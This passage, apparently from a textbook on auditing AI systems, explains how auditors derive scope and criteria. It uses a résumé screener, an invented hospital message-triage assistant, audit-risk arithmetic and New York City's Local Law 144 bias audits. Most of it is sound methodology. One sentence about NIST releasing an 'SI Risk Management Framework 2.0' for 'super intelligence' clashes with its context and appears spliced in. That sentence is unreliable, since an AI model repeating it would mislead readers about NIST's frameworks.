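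Another way to improve on existing frameworks is to work out what every framework of a given kind should contain. Owotogbe and colleagues did this for robustness audits. They screened 2,890 search records, kept the 74 that met their standards for relevance and quality, and drew 43 requirements from those. They call these meta-requirements because each states what an auditing approach should address but lets the specific method vary with the system.

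They then asked 128 practitioners to rate all 43, which produced 5,504 ratings and 586 substantive comments. Practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with the requirement in 81.20% of the ratings. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. In response to the comments, they mostly adjusted wording and clarified what access and evidence an auditor would need, but they also added a 44th requirement about components that an outside supplier controls. The practitioners did not rate this one. It would apply to the résumé program if the program relied on another company's language model, which that company could change without telling the developer.

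This is the best evidence here that people who work with AI share a view of which topics a robustness audit should cover. It provides much less information about how to carry one out. Two practitioners can strongly agree that an audit needs a stated acceptance criterion even if one would accept 90% accuracy and the other would insist on 99%. Nearly every requirement received strong support, so the classification gives little guidance to an auditor who has time for only half of them.

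Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. A trial might give two groups of auditors the same system with known faults, have only one group use the requirements, and compare how many faults each finds. For now, the 81.20% measures professional opinion about the requirements, and only for robustness. A similar survey on fairness might find less agreement.

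### Gaps that depend on the system

Published frameworks leave some choices open on purpose, because the right answer depends on facts about the system being audited. Sample size is an example. Suppose the résumé program is equally likely to select women and men, and an auditor applies the four-fifths rule to a random sample of applications.

| Applicants the program selects | Sample | Chance that the women's rate falls below four-fifths of the men's |
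|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 women and 50 men | About 1 in 4 |
| 30% | 500 women and 500 men | About 1 in 100 |
| 3% | 500 women and 500 men | About 1 in 4 |

A sample of 500 women and 500 men works well for the job where the program selects 30% of applicants. For the more competitive job, the same sample would wrongly suggest discrimination about a quarter of the time, because only about 15 of the women and 15 of the men would be selected. A published framework couldn't have named one sample size that was large enough for the second job without being larger than the first needs. The auditor can calculate a suitable size after choosing the threshold and an acceptable rate of false alarms.

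The intended use matters in the same way. In its testing outline, NIST distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the needs of a particular use and so requires knowing what that use is. A developer could verify that the résumé program reads English and French files correctly without knowing who will buy it. Validation would have to check whether the program suits a particular employer, such as one that receives a third of its applications in Arabic.

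### Gaps that reflect missing knowledge

Other gaps exist because nobody knows how to fill them well. NIST describes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. Comparisons between a program and the people it replaces are also hard to standardise, because AI systems carry out tasks differently from humans. The résumé program might work as well at the end of the day as at the start, unlike a tired recruiter, but reject a strong applicant because of an unusual file layout that no recruiter would notice.

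Engineers often test complicated software by checking each piece separately and then checking how the pieces fit together. NIST explains in its testing outline that this often works badly for AI, because a model can affect the software around it in unpredictable ways. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, is generally not achievable for large models. Test results therefore often describe tendencies, and some objectives cannot be turned into criteria precise enough for an audit that promises high assurance.

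How much is missing depends on the technology. NIST considers supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, relatively mature, with many test methods available. But it says testing methods as a whole are in considerable flux, especially those for evaluating systems where people actually use them. An auditor told to use "appropriate methods" may therefore have an easy choice in one audit and a very hard one in another. The auditor can choose among established tests if the résumé program is a model that learned to score applications from past decisions. But if the employer replaces it with a chatbot that interviews applicants in open conversation, the auditor may find no accepted test of whether it treats a nervous applicant fairly.

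NIST has two proposals for AI standards. By July 2026, the one on documentation had become a full public draft, while NIST still listed the one on testing as an outline. This may be because people find it easier to agree on what a developer should write down than on how to test what the developer has built, though the difference may have other causes.

### Gaps that come from disagreement

More research would not settle every open choice. In the dispute over COMPAS, both sides could calculate both fairness measures but disagreed about which one mattered. NIST expects that testing may never fully resolve some heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour. Leaving "fair" undefined can help a framework win support from both sides of such a dispute.

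Political disagreement can also change which topics a framework includes. NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. Under the 2023 version, organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they map and measure risks. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment on 9 December 2026, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"). An auditor should not treat a topic's omission from a framework as evidence that the system doesn't pose that risk.

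The reason for a gap affects what the auditor should do about it. These examples come from the résumé program and the interviewing chatbot.

| What the framework leaves open | Reason | What the auditor can do before testing |
|---|---|---|
| How many applications to examine | It depends on the selection rate and the threshold | Calculate the number |
| Which languages and file types to test | It depends on who applies | Ask the employer and check the application logs |
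| How to test whether the chatbot is fair to nervous applicants | No accepted test exists | Narrow the claim, or state that the audit cannot reach a conclusion on it |
| How much lower the women's selection rate may be | People disagree about how much inequality to tolerate | Choose a threshold, give the reason and name who chose it |

Mistaking one kind of gap for another leads to bad audits. An auditor who treats the last row as a technical matter may hand it to a statistician, whose choice will then look like a finding. Treating the first row as a matter of opinion may lead an auditor to accept a sample of 50 because the developer thought it was enough.

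Authors do not always say why they left something out. The checklist includes a question about whether the developer's testers are qualified, but it does not specify what qualifications the auditor needs. That might be deliberate, since officials and private auditors have different training, or it might be an oversight. Either way, the auditor has to decide which qualifications are needed, but should not assume that the author considered the matter and found it unimportant.

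### Should frameworks leave these choices open?

Those who want open frameworks can argue that a fixed threshold would be wrong for some systems. Requiring 95% accuracy would be needlessly strict for a program that suggests job titles and far too lax for one that reads scans for tumours. Fixed methods also go out of date, which NIST gives as a reason not to standardise test methods now, because the field is "developing too rapidly". A standard that prescribed tests for résumé classifiers would be little use to an auditor of the chatbot, and the employer might still have to pay for the old tests.

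When developers know an audit's threshold in advance, they can treat it as a target. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify measurements. If every hiring audit used the four-fifths rule to compare the selection rates of women and men, a developer could adjust its program until the ratio reached 0.80 and then stop, without checking results for older applicants or women from ethnic minorities.

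The main argument against a framework that leaves the criterion open is that the choice then falls to the auditor or the auditee, and an auditee usually gains from an easy criterion. For example, a developer who can choose between the difference and the ratio can calculate both and report the one that looks better.

Choices that frameworks leave open also make audits hard to compare, as when one auditor counts shortlisted applicants and another counts interviews. Making these choices takes time too. The Dutch auditors had to assemble a new list of questions for each client, and any other firm that does the same repeats this work.

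The arguments for leaving choices open are strongest for new kinds of system and for thresholds that depend on use. They are much weaker for a program that scores job applications, where test methods exist and many employers want to know the same few things. A framework for hiring tools could reasonably prescribe how to count a selection and set a default threshold that auditors may change if they explain why. Many auditors already use the four-fifths rule as such a default.

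A framework that has to leave the threshold and the method open can still regulate how people choose them. NIST's testing outline would have evaluators document why they made their choices, what they could not measure and how uncertain their results are. A reader could then notice that an auditor had picked an unusually lenient metric, but not that the auditor had tried three others first, so a framework should also require a dated record of the choice from before testing began.

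## From a system's risks to a scope and a list of criteria

The author of a general framework can't know what is most likely to go wrong with a particular system, so the auditor has to find out and choose criteria to match. The work has seven steps:

1. Describe the system and what people use it for.
2. Draw the system boundary, which is the line between what the auditor treats as part of the system and what counts as its surroundings.
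3. List the people the system affects.
4. Identify the ways it could fail them.
5. Rank those failures.
6. Choose which failures become criteria.
7. Record what the audit leaves out, with reasons.

Auditors often have to return to an earlier step. For example, in an interview about possible failures, they may learn of software that nobody mentioned when describing the system.

Much of this order comes from SMACTR, a procedure for audits inside a company before it releases a product. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) names the procedure after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In scoping, the auditors review the system's purpose, confirm which principles it should meet and consider whom it could harm. In mapping, they work out how the system fits together, interview the people who built it and begin a list of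 possible failures. They then collect the documents and sometimes have to write missing ones. Most of the testing comes only after that. In reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers.

SMACTR does not cover how a company should decide which of its systems to audit. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse. Their paper therefore shows how the procedure works, but not how many faults it catches.

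To illustrate the steps, suppose a hospital's patients send it about 2,000 messages a week through its website. A software assistant marks each message urgent, soon or routine and sorts the nurses' queue to match. Before that, another company's program translates Spanish messages into English. The hospital and its figures are invented.

### Describing the system and drawing its boundary

A system's risk depends on its use, so a description of the software alone is not enough. Raji and colleagues take this idea from the regulation of medical devices and note that the same algorithm could pose very different risks if it identifies tumours rather than cats. Likewise, sorting descriptions of symptoms is riskier than sorting questions about parking permits, which is nearly harmless.

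An audit may cover only a system used "within reason", as Vadlamani and colleagues observe, so the auditor also has to decide which uses are reasonable. Misuse that the hospital can easily foresee belongs in the audit. The hospital's website tells patients to phone in an emergency, but some will type "my chest hurts" anyway. An auditor who dismisses this as misuse would exclude the messages for which the ranking matters most.

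The review by Davis and colleagues of audits that extend beyond the model is a useful guide to setting an audit's boundary. They selected 58 documents from 4,259, which together cover six elements of a system: its data, its model, its output, the user's interaction with it, its deployment, and the wider ecosystem of organisations, suppliers and laws around it. The review also identifies three kinds of connection between these elements where an auditor can look for failures.

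| What joins | How it could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Parts of one AI system | The website cuts off each message after 1,000 characters, so the assistant never receives the last lines. |
| An AI system and the people or organisation around it | Nurses work from the top of the queue and end their shift before they reach the bottom. |
| Two or more AI systems | The translation program turns "me falta el aire" (I can't breathe) into "I need some fresh air", and the assistant marks the message routine. |

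These categories come from what auditors examined or proposed to examine, so they don't show where failures are most common. Such failures can still be very serious. Davis and colleagues open with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors.

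An auditor who limits the scope to the model can miss all three failures in the table. Suppose 1,000 urgent messages arrive. The website cuts the vital sentence from 50 of them, and the assistant marks those as routine. It marks 931 of the other 950 (98%) as urgent, and nurses open 90% of these within an hour. The model scores 98% on complete messages, but nurses open only about 838 of the 1,000 urgent messages within an hour.

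Auditors sometimes present the first kind of figure as if it were the second. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by DeGrave and colleagues that claims to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measures only properties of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags). The review found the same substitution in many documents, even though it had selected them for looking beyond the model. It also cites earlier research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

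A boundary can also be too wide. If the audit covered everything that happens to a patient after they write to the hospital, the auditor would have to assess surgeons. This audit's boundary includes the website, the translation program, the assistant, the queue and the nurses' work up to the moment they open a message. It excludes the nurse's reply, on the assumption that the assistant affects when a nurse reads a message rather than what the nurse then decides. That assumption is debatable, since a nurse who sees the label "routine" may read less carefully. The auditor should be ready to move the boundary if interviews suggest this happens.

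### Listing the people affected

In SMACTR, the auditors ask during scoping who is likely to be affected and how, and seek out people from marginalised groups because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The "stakeholder map" they draw up later records who worked on the product and who is helping with the audit, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have a list of engineers and managers rather than of the people affected.

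A system can also affect people who never use it. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) makes this point about social media and suggests a checklist of people to consider for each type of risk. The paper is for auditors working under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

The hospital's list might begin with patients who write in English or Spanish and relatives who write for them. It should also include nurses, who are held responsible for delays, and patients who phone because they have no internet access. If nurses spend the morning on urgent website messages, callers may wait longer than they did before the hospital bought the assistant. Message logs would not show these longer waits because the callers never sent a message.

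### Finding the failures

For this step, Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from safety engineering, where it is standard in fields such as aerospace. The engineers first collect known problems from published research and from the people who built the product. They then go through the design looking for foreseeable failures and work out what each would cause.

Interviews can reveal problems like the website's 1,000-character limit. The website team set the limit years ago to save storage, and the team that built the assistant assumed the assistant would receive whole messages. Patients often leave the most worrying symptom until last, so the limit can cut it off. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing a range of people close to development partly because decisions that each look correct, like these, can cause trouble in combination.

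Meßmer and Degeling start with a person instead of a component. They write a risk scenario, a short five-part description of how a system might harm somebody. The table shows their example about TikTok's main video feed beside one for the hospital.

| Part of the scenario | TikTok | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | An individual user | An individual patient |
| Characteristics | In their early 20s and in a personal crisis | Has heart disease and writes in Spanish |
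| Harm | Sees far too many videos that describe or show self-harm | Waits two days for a reply about breathlessness |
| The system's involvement | The recommender system behind the "For You" feed chooses the videos | The translation softens the symptom, and the assistant marks the message routine |
| Wider effect | A worse mental health crisis among young adults | Worse heart care for Spanish speakers than for others |

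Writing a scenario this way helps separate what people already know from what the audit has to test. In the TikTok example, research can support the claim that people in a crisis are vulnerable, and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that the feed can lead users into long runs of depressing videos. The audit has to test whether the two together raise the risk to users' mental health. The hospital already knows that some heart patients write in Spanish, but not whether translation lowers the urgency of their messages.

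Scenarios can also reveal harm that occurs when every component works as intended. Meßmer and Degeling describe an app that keeps a person in crisis watching videos for hours. Whatever the videos contain, this keeps the person away from friends and family who might help. The hospital callers who wait longer are a similar case, which an engineer looking for broken parts would probably miss. Examining the components is a better way to find problems like the character limit, which no patient could have described. Auditors should use both methods if they have time.

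Even then, some harms will be missing from the list. Raji and colleagues mention critics who argue that governance based only on known risks fails to anticipate a technology's largest effects, as happened before the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest adding open "what if?" questions. At the hospital, one might be, "What if patients learn that the word 'chest' moves them up the queue?"

### Ranking the failures

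The hospital's auditor might now have a list of forty possible failures but only have time to test eight. In SMACTR, auditors rate each risk high, mid or low by combining how likely the failure is with how severe it would be. They judge severity from the earlier interviews and impact assessment. They estimate likelihood partly from how often the failure occurs in tests, so any ranking made before testing is provisional.

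Some auditors multiply the probability of a harm by a severity score. Meßmer and Degeling reject this for harms to fundamental rights. They think the probability of such harms cannot be determined objectively, and they call scoring something like damage to a person's self-esteem "too subjective and even borderline cynical".

Much can depend on the score. Suppose the hospital's auditor rates severity from 1 to 10, where 1 is a prescription that arrives a day late and 10 is a death.

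| Failure | Chance per message | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after a delay | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| A prescription arrives a day late | 1 in 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

The late prescription comes out twenty times more important than the death because a death scores only ten times as high as a day's wait for tablets. Scoring a death at 1,000 would reverse the order. The auditor therefore decided which risk ranks higher by choosing the scale, even though the multiplication makes the ranking look calculated.

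Meßmer and Degeling instead sort scenarios into high and normal priority, with no "low" category because the harms are never trivial. They consider how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the platform already does about it. A scenario in which a platform spreads advertisements for a poisonous fake medicine gets high priority even if few people take the medicine, because the harm is irreversible. Advertisements that make people insecure about their bodies get normal priority on an ordinary platform, since other media carry the same ones, but could get high priority on a platform devoted to fashion.

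This method may not narrow the list enough. If thirty of the hospital's forty failures are serious, all thirty will have high priority and the auditor still has to choose eight. Meßmer and Degeling allow a third, "very high" category for long lists. An auditor also can't ignore likelihood altogether, because almost any system could contribute to a death by some chain of events. *Auditing platforms under the DSA* (Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a response to the European Commission's draft audit rules, asked the Commission to acknowledge the problems with numerical measures of probability and severity. The final rules still have auditors examine how a platform considered probability and severity, but don't tell them to multiply the two.

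A reasonable compromise is to count what the auditor can count and describe the rest in words. The hospital's logs show how many messages exceed 1,000 characters, so the auditor doesn't need to guess. Clinicians and patients are better placed to judge how bad it is to wait two days while short of breath, which the logs can't show.

### Choosing the criteria

A high-ranking failure should become a criterion if it falls inside the boundary and the auditor can get evidence about it. If the auditor cannot get evidence, the report should still list the failure as one the audit could not assess. Otherwise, readers would think nobody had considered it important.

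The framework is useful again here for checking the list. The table uses five headings that Raji and colleagues gave their imaginary company, based on the most common principles in a survey of AI ethics guidelines. Its contents are invented, like the rest of the hospital example.

| Risk | Framework heading | Tailored criterion | Left out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent message lands low in the queue. | Safety and non-maleficence | Of the messages that two clinicians judge urgent, the assistant marks at least 98% urgent, while marking no more than 15% of all messages urgent. | The quality of the nurse's reply, which is outside the boundary |
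| Translation makes Spanish messages sound less urgent. | Justice, fairness and non-discrimination | The share of urgent messages marked urgent is at most two percentage points lower for Spanish than for English. | Eleven other languages, with too few urgent messages to test |
| Nobody reads the messages at the bottom. | Responsibility and accountability | Each shift has a named nurse responsible for routine messages, and a nurse opens every one within a working day. | Delays for patients who phone, because the hospital keeps no record of waiting times |
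| Patients don't know that software sorts their messages, so they don't phone in an emergency. | Transparency | Before a patient can send a message, the website explains the sorting and gives the emergency number. | Whether patients understand the notice, because the budget did not cover interviews |
| The translation company keeps patients' messages. | Privacy | The company deletes every message within 24 hours. | The hospital's own records system, which a separate audit covered in March |

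The criterion on urgent messages applies to each message as the patient typed it. With the earlier figures, the assistant marked 931 of 1,000 such messages urgent, so the hospital fails at 93.1% even though the model alone reached 98%. The 15% limit prevents the hospital from passing by marking everything urgent. The precision of the 98% threshold affects how many messages the auditor must sample.

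Comparing the table with the framework can expose gaps in either. If the table lists no risk under "privacy", the auditor should ask whether the system poses none or whether nobody looked for one. The audit should also cover any serious risk that fits under none of the framework's headings.

A longer list makes for a more thorough check. Davis and colleagues found 33 different qualities assessed across their 58 documents, with an average of about seven per document and 18 in one audit. At the hospital, "accessibility" might prompt a new question about patients who can't type, and "compatibility" one about what happens when the website's software changes. But the list should not set the priorities, because it shows what auditors tend to examine, not what matters most. Technical performance appears in 69% of the documents and oversight in four (6.9%). At the hospital, whether a nurse is responsible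 for the bottom of the queue could matter as much as the model's accuracy.

Thresholds remain a matter of judgement. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a system's results for different groups must be, but have no answer themselves. They note that safety engineers usually define a level below which a risk counts as tolerable, and suggest that people could develop similar standards for ethical risks.

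### Recording what was left out

The reasons for exclusion in the table's last column have different consequences for a reader. A separate audit covered the records system in March, so a reader can look up that report. Nobody knows how well the assistant handles other languages, because there is no data on them. The missing interviews are the most awkward exclusion, because the hospital could meet the transparency criterion with a notice that no patient reads. The auditor should explain that the budget ruled the interviews out, so that the reader doesn't assume patients' understanding didn't matter.

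Auditors also often narrow their scope because they lack access. In their audit of pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues examined one product and left out the company's other tools. Davis and colleagues attribute this to barriers to access. Wilson and colleagues considered it as important to understand what their audit left out as what it covered.

Auditees may propose exclusions that suit them. The hospital might ask the auditor to leave out translation because another company supplies it, but a patient who can't breathe faces the same risk whoever supplies it. If the supplier refused access, the auditor could fairly exclude the translation program's internal workings, but could still compare Spanish messages with the labels they received.

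Some exclusions are so large that, even if the report states them clearly, the remaining criteria fail ISAE 3000's test of completeness. For example, if a third of the hospital's patients wrote in Spanish, an audit of only English messages could not support a general conclusion about the assistant.

### How much testing each criterion needs

The earlier ranking concerns harm to patients. Auditors also have to consider the chance that they themselves will reach the wrong conclusion, which they call audit risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for audits of very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. It requires auditors to analyse this risk separately for each obligation before they begin any audit procedures, and to consider three components. Applied to the hospital's criterion on urgent messages,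 these are

- inherent risk, the chance that the nature of the assistant and its use would lead the hospital to miss the criterion if it had no checks of its own;
- control risk, the chance that the hospital's own checks would fail to prevent or correct the problem in time;
- detection risk, the chance that the auditor's work would then fail to find it.

Financial auditors in the United States have long combined these in a formula:

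audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 0.05 and estimates the inherent risk at 0.8 and the control risk at 0.5. The detection risk may then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor's tests may miss no more than one failure in eight.

Of 100 hypothetical hospitals like this one, 80 would miss the criterion without any checks. The hospitals' own checks fix the problem at half of these, which leaves 40. If the auditor's tests miss one in eight of those, five hospitals, or 5%, pass when they should have failed. The risk is a little higher for somebody reading a favourable report, because even if the auditor never wrongly fails a hospital, only 65 pass, and five of those passes, or about 8%, are wrong.

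The arithmetic is sound, but an auditor rarely has measurements to put into it. Nobody has studied 100 hospitals with this assistant, so the 0.8 and the 0.5 are guesses. If the inherent risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 and the control risk from 0.3 to 0.8, the permitted detection risk could be anywhere from about 0.28 down to 0.06, and the amount of testing required could vary a great deal.

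The components may also depend on one another. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports that critics of the formula object to multiplying the risks as though they were independent, because ignoring a connection can bias the estimate. Suppose the hospital's check consists of a nurse rereading the messages in English translation, and the auditor's clinicians read the same translations. A message that the translation program has softened will look harmless to all of them. Of the 80 hospitals that would miss the criterion without checks, the auditor's tests would overlook one in eight, or ten. If the nurses' rereading fails at the same ten, all of them are among the 40 hospitals with an uncorrected problem. Ten hospitals would then wrongly pass instead of five, and the audit risk would be 10%.

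Auditors can reduce this error by asking how likely their own tests are to catch what the hospital's checks missed. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) similarly warns that the formula gives proper results only if auditors consider the components in relation to each other. Here, the auditor could have Spanish-speaking clinicians read the original messages.

The formula is still useful for planning, even if the auditor replaces the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high". When a failure is likely and the auditee's checks are weak, the auditor has to test more. The European Commission requires auditors to consider all three risks but prescribes no formula. It recommends combining several methods, particularly when a platform's internal controls are weak or incomplete.

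Auditors also shouldn't give credit for checks they have not tested. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8*, a US standard for financial audits, auditors need evidence from testing a company's controls before they can set control risk below the maximum. If the hospital's auditor has only the hospital's word that a nurse rereads the messages, the control risk should stay at 1. With an inherent risk of 0.8, the auditor's tests could then miss at most one failure in sixteen.

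The estimate may need to change during the audit. If the auditor learns that the nurse who does the rereading has been on leave since June, the control risk goes up and the auditor has to test more messages. The European Commission requires auditors of large platforms to update their risk analysis when new evidence materially affects it, and to describe in the report how their methods differed from the plan.

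## How auditors drew criteria from New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's law on hiring tools prescribes a calculation for auditors but does not set a passing result. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

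The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) call it the first law to create a system of third-party audits for AI.

### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in rules it adopted in 2023. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then its impact ratio:

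impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The four-fifths rule uses the same comparison, but the city did not adopt that rule's threshold of 0.8 or any other. In one worked example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, which the department does not call a failure. The department confirms in its answers to common questions that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.33, keep using the tool and comply with Local Law 144, though the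 employer may be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

### What the law leaves undefined

Several other choices can change the published ratio. Applicants can count as selected when they move forward or when the tool assigns them a classification, so the auditor has to decide which event to use. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The City of New York does not require the employers in the pool to have used the tool for the same type of job, so pooling can hide a poor result in one job. The employer may also limit the data to one region or period, and the department says only that the audit should explain why.

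If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data, meaning data that did not come from real use of the tool. The department has not specified what makes an audit statistically significant or what test data should look like.

Because one selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially, the rules let an auditor leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor has to justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In the department's other worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, who fall below the 2% threshold, and 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest selection rate. The women's impact ratio is 0.79, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them.

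This avoids some meaningless alarms, but it may leave the smallest groups without a ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of 13 audit reports in which a fifth of the impact ratios were missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

### Fourteen criteria for one law

Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that has carried out audits under the law since 2022. They wrote 14 criteria for these audits, based on the law's text and their experience testing for bias. The table paraphrases the criteria and compares them with the city's minimum requirements.

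| Group | What the auditee has to show | What the city requires on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Which tool it analysed | An audit of each tool |
| | Which data it used, and why they are suitable | The source of the data and an explanation |
| | Which demographic groups the data cover | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations |
| | What counts as a good or bad outcome for an applicant | A broad definition of selection |
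| | How it calculates the selection or scoring rate | The formulas above |
| | Which group did best and which did worse | A comparison with the group that did best |
| | The impact ratio for every group that did worse | The same |
| | Whether gaps between selection rates are statistically significant | Nothing |
| Governance | Who is accountable for the risk of disparate impact | Nothing |
| | What that person or committee has to do | Nothing |
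| | That they were already doing it before the audit | Nothing |
| Risk assessment | That it assessed the tool's risks within the past year | Nothing |
| | That the assessment identifies risks of bias | Nothing |
| | That it evaluates those risks appropriately | Nothing |

Disparate impact is a legal term for outcomes that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended them. Even the eight criteria on disparate impact go further than the city does. Their sub-criteria require the auditee to list every setting that a user can change, identify those that affect who gets selected, and justify the default values. For example, if recruiters can set the résumé program's passing score at 60 or 80, the impact ratio may be fine at 60 but poor at 80. The auditee also has to show how uncertain each ratio is and name the demographic categories it left out.

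If a ratio is below 0.8, Lam and colleagues require the auditee to justify the disadvantage, but they do not automatically fail the tool. A developer could therefore report a ratio of 0.5, give a reason that the auditor accepts, and meet all 14 criteria. A pass would mean that the developer had analysed its tool competently and put somebody in charge of the problem, which is probably not what an applicant would understand by "passed a bias audit".

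### Why the authors added governance and risk

The law allows auditors to test for more than it requires. It defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact, and the department describes its requirements as minimums.

Lam and colleagues argue that a rigorous analysis of disparate impact requires governance and a risk assessment first. An auditee makes many choices before it calculates a ratio, and someone who has never considered how the tool could be biased may make them badly. These choices matter especially because their auditors check the auditee's analysis instead of running their own. They also report that, in their experience, companies need to make a designated body accountable for bias to reduce it effectively. That is plausible, but they do not compare audits that used these criteria with audits that did not.

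Their best argument is an example in which the auditee notes in its risk assessment that recruiters see candidates in pages, and that those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, who should then ask whether the metric accounts for page position.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and the résumé program ranks them by score, 20 to a page.

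| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Places on the first page | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The city's formula for scoring tools gives the first row, but an auditor who looked only at the scores would have no reason to calculate the second. The rules still require the auditor to report the 1.00, though the auditor can publish the 0.25 beside it. Here the risk assessment has changed what the audit measures, which is a better reason to require an assessment than the fact that good companies usually have one.

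### A ratio below four-fifths that chance could explain

The last of the eight disparate impact criteria concerns statistical significance. Suppose the résumé program selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 30 of 100 women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

Lam and colleagues require a z-test for samples of 30 or more, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, for anything smaller. The z-test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance if the program treated both groups alike. The first step is to find the selection rate for everyone together:

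overall rate = (80 + 30) ÷ (200 + 100) = 0.367

typical chance variation = √(0.367 × 0.633 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 0.059

z = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ 0.059 = 1.69

By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96. This gap is not significant, because a program that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The table also includes two larger samples.

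| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 1.69 | Yes | No |
| 800 of 2,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 5.36 | Yes | Yes |
| 8,000 of 20,000 | 7,600 of 20,000 | 0.95 | 4.10 | No | Yes |

The ratio measures how large the gap is, while the test estimates how easily chance could have produced it. Because the test result also depends on the number of applicants, a tiny gap can be highly significant at a large employer while a serious gap at a small one is not. An auditor who treated "not significant" as "fair" would clear the program in the first row, although the data are consistent with a true ratio as low as 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.06). A more accurate conclusion would be that 300 applicants are too few to tell whether the program is fair.

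An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's method also undermines the statistics because it leaves the choice of protected group until after the data are in, whereas analysts traditionally made that choice beforehand. Suppose a program gives every applicant the same 30% chance of selection, and 100 people apply from each of the 14 combinations of sex and race in the rules. By luck alone, the highest selection rate will typically be around 38% and the lowest around 22%, which is an impact ratio below 0.6. A z-test on those two groups gives about 2.4, which looks significant even though the program is fair, because the test assumes that the auditor picked the two groups in advance. An auditor should therefore name the main comparisons before seeing the results, or require a higher z when making many comparisons.

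### How the vague definitions worked out

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors among them liked the law's aims, but they agreed that it was not a very effective way to bring about audits.

Their complaints began with the law's definition of a tool, which covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the résumé program's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40% therefore needs an audit, while a competitor that uses the same program but reverses the weights does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge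 the decision.

Few audits appeared. Groves and colleagues found 19 in the first six months, including five from vendors, which the law does not require to have audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one. The other companies may have no tool that the law covers, so they did not necessarily break it.

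The auditors also had trouble getting data. Employers were responsible for the audit, but vendors often held the records, and some auditors had to take what one called an "aggressive" approach to get them. Many applicants had not stated their sex or race. The department forbids auditors to infer these, yet interviewees said that some people still guessed them from names. One client had no gender data and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female, though that assumption provides no information about which applicants the tool selected.

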